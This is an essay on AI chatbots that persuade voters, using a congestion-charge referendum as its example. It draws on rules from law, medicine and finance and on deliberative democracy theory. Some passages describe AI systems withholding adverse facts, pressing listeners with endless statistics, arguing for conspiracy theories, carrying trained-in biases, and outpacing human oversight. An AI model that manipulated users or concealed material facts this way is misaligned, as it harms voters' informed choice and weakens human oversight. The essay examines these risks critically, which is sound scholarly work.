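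The assistant can avoid most of this conflict by telling her that it is holding something back. It could say that it has an estimate of how far traffic would fall, and ask whether she wants it now or after she has made her own. She could still think first, and she could end the exercise whenever she liked.

The question of whether the charge is fair to the cleaners is different, because the assistant has no settled answer to withhold. Its training may still have left it leaning toward one answer. If she asks, it should tell her which one, so that she can watch for questions that favor that answer.

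## How courts, medicine and other professions handle unequal skill

Societies already let very skilled people persuade unskilled ones. Barristers address jurors with no legal training, and surgeons recommend operations to patients who know little anatomy. Courts and professional bodies attach conditions to the persuasion rather than asking these experts to be less skilled. Some of those conditions would fit the resident's chat with the AI that argued for the congestion charge.

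Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, points out that the law doesn't regulate persuasion as such, because persuasion happens wherever people reach agreement by talking. The law typically steps in when the assumed equality between people has broken down, as when someone signs a contract because of fraud.

### A lawyer for each side

Jurors can't check most of what a skilled lawyer tells them, so courts let a second lawyer address them. In the early 1960s, Clarence Earl Gideon stood trial in Florida for breaking into a poolroom. He couldn't afford a lawyer, and the judge refused to appoint one because Florida provided them only in capital cases. Gideon questioned witnesses and argued his innocence about as well as a layman could, and the jury convicted him.

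In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states must provide lawyers for defendants too poor to hire one. It reasoned that governments hire lawyers to prosecute and defendants with money hire lawyers to defend them, so both sides evidently think lawyers are necessary. It also quoted an earlier judgment warning that an innocent person without a lawyer may be convicted because he "does not know how to establish his innocence". Gideon was acquitted at a second trial, where he had a lawyer. The right covers only criminal cases, so an American tenant facing eviction can't rely on it.

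European human rights law calls a similar idea "equality of arms." In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered a libel suit that McDonald's had brought against two campaigners over a leaflet about the company. One campaigner was a part-time bar worker who earned at most £65 a week, and the other was an unwaged single parent. The trial lasted 313 court days and involved 130 witnesses and about 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's spent an estimated £10 million or more on lawyers, while the campaigners got no legal aid and mostly represented themselves.

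The British government argued that the trial judge had helped the pair, for instance by rewording their questions to witnesses, and that volunteer lawyers had advised them. The European judges found that neither kind of help could replace an experienced lawyer who knew the case. They held that each side needs a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage, though the two sides don't need equal resources. Whether that requires legal aid depends on the stakes, the complexity of the case and how well the person can represent herself. In an earlier case, the court decided that an experienced journalist could manage without legal aid in a two-week libel trial about one main allegation.

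The resident has little at stake personally and speaks well for herself, but she can hardly answer 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. If the campaign's chatbot offered to help her think of objections to its own case, then by the court's reasoning that help, like the judge's help to the campaigners, would be useful but would not replace having someone argue her side.

Having a lawyer for each side also protects the listener. Sarra separates persuasion, the psychological effect on an audience, from persuasiveness, which an argument has if it withstands rational objections. Such an argument may still fail to persuade anyone, perhaps because the audience is prejudiced. Trials are designed to test persuasiveness, since each lawyer has a strong incentive to object to the other's arguments. The AI debate protocol copies this arrangement.

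### Screening experts and limiting speeches

An opponent's objections may not help jurors who can't follow either side's science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method before the jury hears the conclusions. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether the field accepts it.

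The screening keeps a fluent expert with a bad method from addressing the jury. But it moves the problem of a novice evaluating an expert from the jury to the judge, who usually isn't a scientist either. Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained at the time that the ruling might turn judges into amateur scientists.

American rule-makers have considered extending this check to machines. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the Texas Law Review, reproduces an August 2025 version of the proposed Rule 707. Judges would have to apply the test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action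 for now and planned further study, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect for over three years. The rule would govern only evidence in court, so it wouldn't apply to a campaign's chatbot.

Courts also limit how much a lawyer can say. In the early nineteenth century, lawyers could address the U.S. Supreme Court for days. The Court cut this to two hours a side in 1849 and now normally allows half an hour. Equal limits stop a richer or faster side from winning by saying more, though each side can still choose which facts to present. The slower pace and shorter messages had a similar effect when they removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters.

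### When the other side is absent

In an ordinary trial, a lawyer can leave out an unfavorable fact because the opponent can raise it. The North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (1998) says that good lawyers often disclose such evidence anyway and explain why it should carry little weight, but that they generally don't have to.

The rule changes when a judge hears only one side (an ex parte proceeding). For example, a woman might ask for an emergency order to keep her former partner out of the house before he knows about the hearing. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct covers such cases, and states adopt their own versions. Nebraska's requires the lawyer to tell the court every material fact they know that will help it reach an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". If the woman's lawyer knows of a video that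 contradicts part of her account, the lawyer must tell the judge about it.

*Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, a chapter on legal ethics, explains that when no opponent is present, the judge depends wholly on the lawyer for the facts, yet must still consider the absent person's position.

The judge in this example knows whom the lawyer works for and has heard hundreds of advocates. The legal profession still doesn't think this knowledge is enough protection. That counts against the idea, supported by Breakey's account, that a label makes a one-sided chatbot fair. If a judge needs more than a warning when nobody else supplies the facts, the resident probably does too.

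The North Carolina opinion shows that a lawyer doesn't always have to disclose unfavorable facts when the other side is absent. In that case, a lawyer's client had applied for disability benefits, and the client's doctor had written a letter saying the client wasn't disabled. Nobody appears for the government at such hearings, yet the bar decided that the lawyer didn't have to submit the letter. A likely reason is that the judge must investigate the facts on both sides. The duty to disclose therefore seems to depend on whether anyone else will look for the missing facts.

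| Setting | Is an opponent present? | Who looks for missing facts? | Must the persuader volunteer adverse facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | Yes | The opponent | Generally not |
| Disability benefits hearing | No | The judge | No, according to the North Carolina opinion |
| Request for an emergency order | No | Nobody | Yes |
| Resident's chat with the campaign's AI | No | Only the resident | No equivalent rule |

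By this reasoning, a chat where the listener checks nothing is most like the request for an emergency order. Under a similar rule, the AI could keep arguing for the charge but would have to tell the resident, without being asked, that New York's early results rest on uneven data, that speeds inside the zone rose by only 4%, and that people who work nights might have no bus to take instead.

The lawyer's duty covers only facts the lawyer knows, and it is hard to say what an AI knows. A model may never mention a fact that was in its training data, and its operator could then claim ignorance. To test what the model knows, an auditor could open a separate chat with it, without the campaign's instructions, and ask for the best evidence against the charge. The model could have told the resident anything important that it readily produces there.

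A skilled AI could also obey the rule without becoming less persuasive, by disclosing each awkward fact and immediately explaining it away, as a lawyer would. Research on persuasion has generally found that messages which raise an objection and answer it persuade people more than messages which ignore it. This is acceptable when the answer is sound. But if the AI can produce a plausible answer to anything, the disclosure mainly makes it look honest, as the concessions of Dziuda's biased expert do. The campaign could reduce this problem by letting its opponents write the short list of adverse facts and showing the list before the argument starts.

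Defenders of one-sided chatbots can reply that a voter is in a different position from a judge. A judge who hears only one side can order an absent man out of his home that afternoon, while a voter has weeks to decide and will probably hear the other side from leaflets and neighbours. Human canvassers also have no duty to disclose adverse facts. This is a good argument about a single chat, but it depends on the voter actually hearing the other side. Courts have rules to ensure that the other side can be heard. In American federal courts, an emergency order made without notice normally expires within 14 days, and the absent person can ask to be heard sooner.

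The case for a duty of candour is stronger for a general assistant that a listener consults about everything than for a declared advocate she talks to once, because she may never seek a second opinion on what the assistant tells her.

### What doctors must say, and how hard they may push

Medicine is closer to the resident's situation than a trial is, because one expert talks to one layperson in private. The doctor and patient usually want the same outcome, but they can still disagree about what matters.

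In 1959, a surgeon in Washington operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without telling him that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis. Canterbury was partly paralysed afterwards, although he had also fallen from his hospital bed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an appeals court ruled that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, regardless of what doctors customarily disclose. It also ruled that a doctor may not stay silent merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thinks they need.

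*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015, concerned an obstetrician who didn't tell her patient about a risk. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and small, and her baby had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during birth. Her obstetrician didn't routinely mention this risk because she thought most diabetic women would then ask for a caesarean, which she didn't consider to be in their interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The obstetrician withheld the information to protect a conclusion she sincerely believed, which closely resembles what Breakey calls rational manipulation.

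The UK judges also said that a doctor must disclose a risk that would matter to this particular patient, even if most people wouldn't care about it. They added that a doctor doesn't meet this duty by bombarding the patient with technical information she can't reasonably be expected to grasp. An AI that buried one important drawback among 37 facts would fail that standard, even if every fact were accurate.

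The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, said in its 2008 guidance on consent that doctors could recommend the option they thought best but must not put pressure on the patient to accept it. Nobody can draw that line exactly, but how a doctor responds to a refusal helps to locate it. A doctor who gives a recommendation with reasons, answers questions and then accepts a refusal is recommending, not pressing. McKenna's doctor pressed Craig to accept a device by arguing at length. GPT-4 did something similar to the consultants when it met each challenge with more statistics, and an AI can keep that up without getting tired or running out of time.

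Genetic counsellors have traditionally gone further and avoided recommending anything. They help people with decisions such as whether to take a test for an inherited disease or continue a pregnancy. Their profession developed after eugenics had given it good reason to distrust experts' opinions about who should have children. It adopted an ideal of non-directive counselling, in which the counsellor explains the facts and options so that clients can decide according to their own values.

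The ideal is hard to meet. In a 1997 study of 131 genetic counselling sessions, the psychologist Susan Michie and her colleagues counted an average of almost six pieces of advice per session. Clients often ask what the counsellor would do, and a refusal can seem evasive. Still, the division of labour would suit the congestion charge fairly well, with the AI supplying the traffic figures and the resident deciding what is fair.

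### What a financial adviser owes a client

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally required to act in another person's interest. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*, another U.S. Supreme Court case of 1963, a firm sent a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960 it bought shares, recommended them as long-term investments, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose. The regulator didn't have to prove that any recommendation was false or that any subscriber lost money. The Court held that an adviser must disclose all material facts to clients, including its own financial interest in a recommendation.

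The campaign's chatbot is not a fiduciary, since it works for the campaign and says so. A general assistant is harder to classify, because people use it as an adviser but another company may be paying to influence what it recommends. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's personal data as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting them and its directors owe a duty to shareholders. Their objection has some force against an AI company that sells advertising, and less against one funded by subscriptions.

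Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration. A campaign that has labelled its chatbot as an advocate might likewise feel free to make it more one-sided.

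### Whether these arrangements work

Giving each side a lawyer doesn't necessarily make the two sides equal, because the outcome can depend heavily on which lawyer a defendant gets. In Philadelphia, a rota assigned about one in five poor murder defendants to public defenders and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. James Anderson and Paul Heaton found in 2012 that the public defenders' clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to receive a life sentence. Because the rota assigned cases almost at random, differences in the defendants' guilt are unlikely to explain the gap.

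The result doesn't isolate skill at arguing, because the public defenders worked in teams and had investigators, while the appointed lawyers were badly paid and had reasons not to spend long on a case. But it shows that the right established in Gideon's case guarantees a lawyer but not an equal one. A rule that every campaign chatbot must be matched with an opposing one would probably have the same weakness.

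Trials of legal help outside the criminal courts have had mixed results. James Greiner and colleagues randomly offered Massachusetts tenants facing eviction either a lawyer for the whole case or only limited help. In one court, about two thirds of those offered a lawyer for the whole case kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. A similar trial in a specialised housing court found no clear difference. In another of Greiner's trials, on appeals over unemployment benefits, an offer of help from law students made no clear difference to who won and delayed the decisions. Unequal skill seems to matter a great deal in some proceedings and little in others, which fits the European judges' view that it depends on the case.

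The evidence from medicine is stronger, but it concerns a different device. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain a decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters most to them. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a review updated in 2024, pooled 209 randomised trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 adults. It compared the aids with usual care, which was sometimes general information and sometimes nothing.

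| Outcome | Effect of decision aids |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 94% more likely |
| Choice that matched the person's informed values | 75% more likely |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference |
| Length of the consultation, if used during it | 1.5 minutes longer |

Cochrane has high confidence in the findings on knowledge, risk and passivity, and moderate confidence in the finding on values, which comes from only 21 of the trials. Few trials reported clearly whether participants or staff knew who had received an aid. The aids also supplement a clinician rather than argue with one, so the review can't show that they would protect anyone from a hostile persuader.

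It does show that a short, balanced document can inform people without taking much time. An extra minute and a half is far less than the resident would need to check the AI's claims. A city could publish a similar aid for the charge, listing the expected effects on traffic, air, shops and night workers and including questions about which matter most to the reader. The resident could read it before opening the chat.

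### What carries over to AI

Professional rules work partly because the people bound by them have something to lose. A lawyer who misleads a judge can lose their licence and their living. An AI can't be penalised in this way, so the penalty must fall on the company that made it or the campaign that uses it. That may be enough, since companies respond to penalties, but a campaign could escape them by dissolving the day after the vote.

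Sarra thinks it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for an AI's persuasion, because persuasion between people normally implies an intention, and responsibility usually follows from that intention. In Sarra's view an AI has no mental states, so keeping intention in the definition of persuasion risks treating the machine as a person, while dropping it risks treating people as machines. The law can avoid this problem where there is a duty to disclose. Montgomery didn't have to prove that her obstetrician meant her harm, only that the information was missing and that she would have chosen differently with it. A court could apply the same test to a chatbot's operator without deciding whether the software intended anything.

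Proving harm would be much harder. Montgomery's son had injuries that a court could compensate. If a chatbot misled the resident, she would have cast one vote that she later regretted, and she could hardly show how it had harmed her. Lawsuits by individuals would therefore do little to enforce a duty of candour. Bar associations can discipline a lawyer without waiting for a victim to sue, so their model fits AI better, but it needs an organisation with the power to inspect conversations.

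Opposing lawyers also belong to the same profession. They learn the same rules, appear before the same judges and will probably meet again, so a reputation for hiding facts hurts them. Rival chatbots have no shared professional body, though their makers could in principle form one. Many campaigns are likely to buy models from a few companies, so a rule those companies built into their models would cover a large share of the chats, but not those of campaigns that used other models.

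The last difference is the number of conversations. One canvasser working eight-hour days would need more than 12 years to talk to 100,000 residents for 14 minutes each, while a chatbot could do it in a weekend. A doctor who leaves out a risk harms their own patients, but patients elsewhere may hear about it from someone else. If a chatbot's instructions leave out the uneven data, every resident who uses it misses the same fact, so comparing notes with a neighbour won't reveal it.

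Scale also makes an AI easier to supervise than a professional. Nobody records most medical consultations, and a regulator usually learns about a bad doctor from complaints. A chatbot's conversations leave a written record, and an auditor can test the chatbot before anyone uses it. The auditor could run 10,000 test chats with different simulated residents and count how often the AI mentioned the uneven data without being asked. If it did so too rarely, the campaign could correct the instructions once for everybody.

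## Democratic deliberation with a participant who argues better than everyone

A chatbot that passed every audit could still have a large influence on a vote about the congestion charge. If 100,000 residents talk to it and it changes how 2 in every 100 of them vote, it changes 2,000 votes, far more than any one canvasser could. Méndez (2014), in *Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes*, describes persuasion as a way of gaining extra votes. Even if each conversation was fair, the residents together may still object, because a democracy is supposed to give them a roughly equal say.

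### The deliberative ideal

Deliberative democrats think a law gets its legitimacy from public discussion among citizens, not only from their votes. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is the best-known source of this idea. *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas, 1998) describes a discussion in which everyone affected takes part, all relevant contributions are heard, and only "the unforced force of the better argument" determines whether each person says yes or no. By his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in such a discussion. Anyone who claims something is true also takes on a duty to defend it against future objections.

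Habermas had earlier found something like this ideal in the coffee houses and salons of early modern Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, people there treated differences in rank as private matters, so in principle only their arguments counted. Nearly all of them were educated men with property, though. Habermas also thought states and companies later learned to manipulate public debate through public relations.

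In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), the American philosopher Joshua Cohen set out the conditions in more detail. He says that participants should be both formally and substantively equal. They are formally equal if the rules let each of them make proposals, criticise and decide on the same terms. They are substantively equal if wealth and power don't affect their chances to contribute. At a public meeting about the charge, a rule giving everyone three minutes would provide formal equality. Substantive equality would also require that a cleaner on the night shift be able to attend.

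Rost (2026) writes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, for Rawls, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and officials must justify their use of that power with reasons everyone can follow. Rost points out that Rawls tests the content of a justification, while Habermas tests the process that produced the law. An AI could meet Rawls's standard by giving citizens clear reasons and still fail Habermas's by arguing in their place.

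None of these conditions requires equal influence. Méndez gives the example of three campers who want a dry place to cook before a storm. A rock climber suggests stretching a tarpaulin between two poles, and another camper wants to tie it to the trees. The third, an engineer, sides with the climber because rain is less likely to pool on that design. The climber has the most influence, but nobody has reason to complain, since all three wanted to stay dry and each could speak. By this reasoning, an AI with better arguments about the charge should have more influence than anyone else.

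AI's influence may not come from better arguments. Its lead over human debaters disappeared when it wrote at their speed and length, and GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. Under the deliberative ideal, influence is legitimate when it comes from having the better case, not from writing 300 words in a second.

### Skill and status before AI

Long before chatbots, critics doubted that the better argument wins when people deliberate. Sanders (1997) argued against deliberation because some citizens are better than others at putting their views in the calm, reasoned form it rewards, and because listeners take some people more seriously whatever they say. Both advantages tend to go to people who are already privileged. She wanted citizens to be able to give testimony about their own lives without having to turn it into an argument about the common good.

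In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young objects to a related demand, that citizens set aside their particular attachments and look for what they have in common. The cleaner knows what it is like to get home at 3 a.m. without a bus, and the meeting loses that knowledge if it asks her to speak only as a member of the general public.

Cohen accepts part of this criticism. In an essay discussed in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he says that the ideal simply assumes there are no inequalities of power, and that gross inequalities reduce our confidence in real deliberation.

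A very persuasive AI changes the pattern of inequality. A lawyer can out-argue the cleaner, but other lawyers can answer back, and no lawyer has time to talk to the whole city. An AI that out-argues everyone has an advantage over the lawyer too. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead was only slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue. Such an AI could therefore make the lawyer and the cleaner more equal to each other, while giving whoever writes its instructions an advantage over both.

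The AI also talks to residents separately. Suppose one resident in a thousand can spot the flaw in an argument. A meeting of 1,000 people then has a 63% chance of including at least one such person, and if that person speaks up, everyone hears the objection. In 100,000 private chats, about 100 residents will spot the flaw, but the other 99,900 may never hear about it. Private conversations remove the main way ordinary people make up for one another's weaknesses in argument.

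### Knowing best and being in charge

Even if the AI were correct, that would not give it the right to rule, according to Estlund's (2007) argument in *Democratic Authority*. He calls the inference from expertise to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government. Estlund thinks that political authority therefore needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race may rule others, but many mistaken views still qualify. So someone who reasonably doubts that an AI is an expert doesn't have to accept its rule, even if the AI is an expert.

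But a persuader doesn't give orders. The charge will pass only if the residents vote for it, so Estlund's objection doesn't directly count against the campaign's chatbot. It does undermine one defence of such systems, that an AI may as well win every public argument if its conclusions are correct. If most voters adopted whatever it concluded, it would in practice be ruling them without their ever having agreed to it.

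Estlund also argues that democratic laws bind people partly because discussion and voting find the right answer more often than chance would. A coin flip would treat everyone equally, since nobody would have any influence over it, but hardly anyone would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where a jailer has a duty to respect even a wrong verdict because trials have some tendency to get things right. On this account, an AI could weaken a vote's authority without giving any orders, by making voters collectively worse at finding the right answer.

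Rost examines the more extreme case of an AI that holds limited political authority and is far more capable than the people overseeing it. In existing institutions, one safeguard can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governor and appoint a new one. Rost argues that these safeguards all depend on the overseers' ability to judge performance, so they fail together when the gap in ability becomes too wide. The same could happen with persuasion, because the resident's questions, the opponents' rebuttals and the auditor's tests all depend on someone being able to recognise a bad argument.

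Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it, and we haven't reached the second kind yet. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem. A campaign's hidden instructions to a chatbot are a problem of the same kind, and residents can understand each sentence the chatbot writes even if they can't check them all. Rost also assumes a single AI, but acknowledges that rival systems might keep one another in check.

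### The case for the many

The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a reason to rely on citizens even when experts know more than any of them. She argues that a group of people who think in different ways can reach better decisions than individual experts, however capable, because its members notice different problems and get stuck in different places.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of how the US allocates donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they would gain. People objected that this might be unfair to the elderly and neglect medical urgency. After public consultations with patients, doctors and other experts, a new formula weighed ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process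 took 20 years.

Voting can also pool knowledge, and a simple calculation shows how an AI might interfere. Suppose that 100,000 voters each have a 55% chance of being right about whether the charge would cut traffic, and that their errors are independent. The majority will almost certainly be right. Now suppose that a fraction *f* of them adopt whatever one AI concludes, and that the AI is right 90% of the time. When it is wrong, the share of voters who are right falls to

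0.55 × (1 − *f*),

which is less than half if *f* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Once more than about 9% of voters follow the AI, the whole city makes its mistakes, and the majority's accuracy drops from near certainty to 90%. This happens even though the AI is far more accurate than any individual voter.

The result depends on voters doing better than chance without the AI. If each had a 45% chance of being right, perhaps because of a popular misconception, the majority would almost always be wrong, and the same 9% would raise the majority's accuracy to 90%. Real voters also share newspapers and neighbours, so their errors are never independent. The calculation shows how much influence a small group can have when its members all make the same mistakes, not how well real elections work.

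Landemore's argument is also limited because, as Rost notes, it compares people who share the same basic kind of mind and leaves open whether a diverse crowd would still do better than an AI whose abilities differ from theirs in kind. AI may also reduce the diversity that the argument relies on. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Epistemic Risks* that feedback between people and AI systems is already making ideas more uniform. They think AI could greatly improve how societies reason, but that this won't happen by default.

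### Participant, advocate or mediator

One response is to keep AI out of the discussion. Rost says that a governing AI would fail Habermas's test because it takes no part in human communication. A campaign's chatbot also wouldn't be affected by the decision, and a better argument couldn't change its position, because the campaign chose it. But Habermas also wanted every relevant contribution to get a hearing, and a ban would exclude some good arguments. A meeting could admit an argument that an AI wrote if a citizen put it forward and answered questions about it. Someone would then have to defend the argument, which would discourage people from submitting arguments they don't understand.

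AI could also help everyone make their case. The cleaner could describe her journey home and have an assistant turn it into a submission as polished as one by the shop owners' lawyer. This would meet part of Sanders's objection, but it might strengthen Young's if the assistant replaced the details of the cleaner's night with the language of policy. And if 5,000 residents each sent the council a well-argued submission, at three minutes each they would take 250 hours to read. The council would probably ask an AI to summarise them, and the cleaner's influence would then depend on the summary.

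In the remaining role, the AI argues for nobody and looks for what a group can agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested such a mediator, which they named the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. It usually worked with groups of five:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
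2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used the predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revised the statement, and the participants voted again.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, who had received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. However, the mediators weren't professionals, and they didn't get to revise their drafts in response to criticism.

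The researchers also measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 60. After the machine's mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides typically moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals about one switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The mediation seems to have mattered, because the score didn't change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

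The machine's first statements gave minorities about as much weight as their share of the group, which was 29% on average. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 36%. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from Britain. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the change the machine caused.

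Tessler told reporters that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", as quoted in Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024). The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the researchers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, and predicting what each person will endorse is also useful to a persuader. The main difference is that a mediator has no conclusion of its own to promote. The researchers found no clear sign that opinions in the assembly followed a tilt in the machine's statements, but their estimate was slightly in that direction, and the test could have missed a small bias.

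The machine doesn't check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include. If all five members of a group believed that the poorest residents mostly drive, the machine would probably base their agreement on that mistake. The Knight Institute essay raises the fairness concern that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. Since predicted votes decide which drafts a group sees, those people could lose some influence before the group votes.

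Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The participants in these experiments never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the participants missed the chance to build relationships. That may be a small loss for a single question about traffic, but if a city's residents always settled their differences through AI, they might get little practice at doing it themselves.

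### Who supplies the arguments

All three roles give power to the companies that make the models. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, compares AI persuaders to the Sophists, ancient Greek teachers of rhetoric who would construct an argument for any conclusion a customer wanted. Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people rely on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks to supply them. McKenna calls this the "marketplace of arguments" and thinks it works well when it offers a representative sample of the arguments on each side. AI can produce arguments in huge numbers, but only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could determine which arguments people hear on almost any issue, and McKenna thinks this would be worrying even if they meant well.

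McKenna doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people. The 2026 experiments have made that doubt harder to maintain, at least for text chats. But the argument doesn't depend on great persuasive skill, because mediocre arguments could dominate a debate if there were enough of them.

The campaign, as a user, chooses a conclusion and pays for a chatbot to argue for it, but it influences only the people it reaches. The supplier, the company that trained the model, decides what the model refuses to argue and how it answers people who ask for neutral advice. The company's choices could affect both campaigns and the assistant on the resident's phone, and the company could influence votes in thousands of cities without taking part in any of them.

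Equal access would mostly correct inequalities between users. If the city gave every local group the same model and the same computing budget, the night cleaners could answer the shop owners with arguments of similar quality. This gain would bring their debate closer to the contest between equal opponents in which persuasive skill seems to help the truth.

Equal access to chatbots wouldn't give the shop owners and the cleaners equal audiences. If the shop owners' chatbot reached 100,000 residents, the cleaners' reached 5,000, and each won 2 votes per 100 conversations, the shop owners would gain 2,000 votes and the cleaners 100. Equal access also wouldn't give residents more time to check what the chatbots told them. People with more free time and better organisation would probably still use the tools more, just as they already take part more in public consultations.

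Giving both campaigns the same model would not reduce its supplier's power, and could increase it. Suppose that training has left the model slightly better at arguing for a proposed charge than against it, so that it changes 2.2 votes per 100 conversations when arguing for the charge and 1.8 when arguing against. If each side holds 100,000 conversations, the charge gains a net 400 votes, though neither campaign did anything unfair. It would help to test independently how well each model argues for each side, and to use models from several companies, as long as their biases differed.

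McKenna expects people to fight over such tests too. If public health officials used AI to argue for a new vaccine, anyone who thought the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits would deny that the AI was arguing for the truth. If rules required a chatbot to be accurate or balanced, people would argue over what counts as accurate or balanced. In the resident's city, each side would probably say that a fair test was rigged in favour of the other.

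Estlund's account of authority offers a partial answer. He thinks a tax law can bind someone who rightly believes it is unjust, if it came from a properly working democratic process that heard her objections. Likewise, the city only needs to adopt its rule about chatbots in a way that qualified points of view can accept, even if some residents don't consider the rule neutral. But the residents would have to adopt it before the chatbots started campaigning, or they might choose the rules on the advice of the chatbots they were trying to regulate.
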